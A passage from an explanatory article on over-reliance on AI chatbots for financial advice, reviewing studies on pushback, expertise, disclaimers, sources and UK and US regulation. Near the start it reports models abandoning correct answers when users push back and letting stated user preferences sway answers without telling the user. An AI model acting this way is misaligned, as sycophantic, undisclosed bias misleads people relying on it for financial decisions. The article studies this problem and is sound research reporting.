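| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

Zhao and colleagues at Writer, the company behind FailSafeQA, describe the effect of pushback as low to modest. That description fits GPT-5.2, which gained from a second attempt, but when the user proposed a wrong answer, Opus 4.5 lost 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 42.

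Preferences lowered most models' scores more, often with no sign to the user. The influence of the preferences went unmentioned in 76% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers and 52% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The researchers wrote the preferences to contradict each answer, so the test shows a bad case rather than a typical one. But many chatbots now remember their users' opinions, which may include enthusiasm for a particular share. Using a second model to remove the preferences from the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score to 67% and Gemini's to 61%, still well below their normal scores.

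### Knowledge and expertise

Even a careful user can miss an error that takes specialist knowledge to see. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, both of which they could find by looking at the table. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions of the emissions categories, although the rules were on every screen.

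The suggestion for another table, from BlackBerry, was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people handled it correctly. A lack of knowledge led people to reject a right answer as well as accept wrong ones. Each of the two low figures probably comes from a single table, so the exact percentages don't mean much. A saver checking a chatbot's pension advice faces a similar problem, because they can easily notice a wrong salary but not a wrong contribution limit.

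If knowledge reduces over-reliance, experts should do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares studies in which people used AI to analyse data. It counts nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of those that found it recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with relevant training unfamiliar tasks. The other three gave real experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. The four studies that found none also used real experts and realistic tasks. These groups include ten studies that found automation bias, not nine, but the discrepancy doesn't change the pattern.

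Experts working on a familiar task differ from online workers in motivation as well as knowledge, since online workers often earn more by finishing quickly. Someone investing their own savings has a strong motive but perhaps little knowledge, so neither experts nor online workers are a good guide to how a typical chatbot user would behave.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the advice in 3.9% of trials, and the other group did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates estimated by a statistical model were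 8.3% and 18.2%.

The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what they would get by guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Identifying aircraft in ten seconds is also very different from choosing a pension, so the study is at most weak evidence that training helps.

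### Disclaimers and stated confidence

The simplest remedy is a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong AI answers and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students were no less likely to take diagnostic advice from ChatGPT when they saw its standard warning. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

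*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) included financial texts with the disclaimer "This is general information, not financial advice". The 52 participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. Across all topics, the average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top and 3.23 for small print, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the average was 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are probably a poor measure of real influence. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it.

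Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. A financial chatbot, for example, could carry a note that it often gives last year's tax limits. None of the studies they review tested such a note on financial advice.

A system can also state how reliable it is. In the aircraft experiment, some participants learned that their adviser had been extensively tested, and others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the one still in testing. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%, so the information made almost no difference. This information described the adviser in general, not its confidence in each answer.

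The confidence a model expresses in an answer helps only if it matches the model's accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues report that people were better at judging a model's accuracy when its explanations reflected its internal confidence. But models may express the least doubt when people want advice. When Okumura asked for concrete recommendations or reasons to support them, only one of 200 answers kept the appropriate caution about cause and effect.

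### Sources and explanations

Source links make answers easier to check, and Blanchard and colleagues found that they were among the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers. With a link to the tax authority's page on pension allowances, for example, a reader can check an answer in a minute instead of searching for the page. The review gives the direction of the effect but not a typical size, and the studies it covers weren't about money.

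Links and searches don't always help people catch wrong answers. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people could look anything up but still accepted wrong answers. Those who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search weren't. People chose their own sources, so the greater accuracy may come from the kind of people who consulted another AI tool rather than from the tool itself. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to believe a false or misleading article. Someone checking a financial answer could similarly be misled by old web pages with outdated tax rates.

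Explanations can worsen over-reliance because, according to Blanchard and colleagues, they increase reliance on incorrect answers as well as correct ones. In one study, explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions, perhaps because the answer felt complete. Yazan and colleagues cite another study in which people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help became less accurate when its explanation was wrong. But in the South Korean pension experiment, a short explanation had no reliable effect.

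Users can check a chatbot's answer against a source outside the model, but an explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake, so it gives little protection to users who can't judge the reasoning. Explanations that list their assumptions may be an exception. For example, if a pension answer lists the assumption that the user has made no earlier contributions this year, the user can immediately tell whether that is true.

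### Deciding first and asking a person

Another option is to make people form their own view before they see the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which this led to more appropriate use of AI and more accurate decisions, and in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation first. Bengio and colleagues report that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract the habit of fixing on the first suggestion.

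The financial evidence is less direct. Everyone in the pension experiment chose a portfolio before seeing the AI's version, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing first reduced the AI's influence. Choosing first also suits some questions better than others. A saver can decide how much risk feels acceptable before asking a chatbot, but can't form a useful opinion about a tax limit they have never heard of.

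Chatbots often tell users to consult a professional. None of the 18 studies listed in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested whether people do so, or whether it leads to better decisions. For most British adults, consulting a professional would also mean paying for advice they don't currently take. It would be cheaper for a professional to check the AI's answers before customers see them, but a superficial check could backfire. The researchers who ran the German savings bank experiment warned that a banker's involvement could make customers trust bad advice more. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, the expert label made people more willing to follow advice, even though some of the labels were false.

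### Rejecting good advice

Making people doubt every AI answer reduces over-reliance but also leads them to reject correct answers. Beck and colleagues found that, among the 1,230 participants who had completed an earlier survey on their attitudes to AI, those with more negative views caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. They were still more accurate overall, partly because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. With an AI that makes few mistakes, the same scepticism could lower accuracy.

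The balance between rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones depends on the error rate. For example, suppose a chatbot answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and users accept 80% of all its answers. A new warning then cuts acceptance to 60% for wrong answers and 70% for right ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 |
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 63 |

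The warning prevents two mistakes but also stops people from using good advice nine times. It is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs at least 4.5 times what the average right answer is worth. That is plausible for pension transfers but less so for household budgets. If the chatbot were right only half the time, the same warning would prevent ten mistakes and stop people from using good advice five times.

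Some users already doubt AI answers too much. Yazan and colleagues describe participants who checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans.

Kahn and colleagues report that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person changed their answer, and the number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first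 answer.

### Rules and redress

Disclosure is also a common legal remedy. Blanchard and colleagues point to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires firms to inform users about AI and make AI-generated content identifiable. The evidence on disclaimers suggests that these notices won't do much to stop people from acting on wrong answers. They may not protect the firm either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

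In the UK, a firm generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give people personal recommendations about investments. An authorised firm remains responsible for advice it produces with AI. It must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A customer who receives bad advice can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. If the firm has collapsed, the customer may be able to claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. Neither body covers advice from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

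The main British change in 2026 was targeted support, which began in April. It lets authorised firms with the right permission suggest a product or course of action to a group of customers in similar circumstances, such as people withdrawing money from their pensions too quickly. The firm doesn't have to assess each person's whole situation, as it would for full advice, and customers can still complain to the ombudsman. Targeted support could give people without an adviser a regulated alternative to a chatbot, but a suggestion designed for a group may miss a fact that matters to one member, such as a roof that needs replacing next year.

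FINRA, the body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, covered generative AI in its annual oversight report of December 2025. The report creates no new rules. In it, FINRA reminds firms that their existing duties on supervision, record-keeping and fair communication apply whatever technology they use. FINRA suggests that firms test their AI systems, monitor prompts and outputs, and have people check the results. It also warns about AI agents that act without human approval. The duties apply to FINRA's member firms, not to the developer of a general chatbot that a saver uses at home.

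The same wrong answer can therefore leave two people with different rights. If a British bank's investment service gives a customer unsuitable advice, the bank has to deal with the complaint, and the customer can take it to the ombudsman for free. Someone who got the same advice from a general chatbot has to find the error without help, and would then have to persuade the developer to pay or sue.
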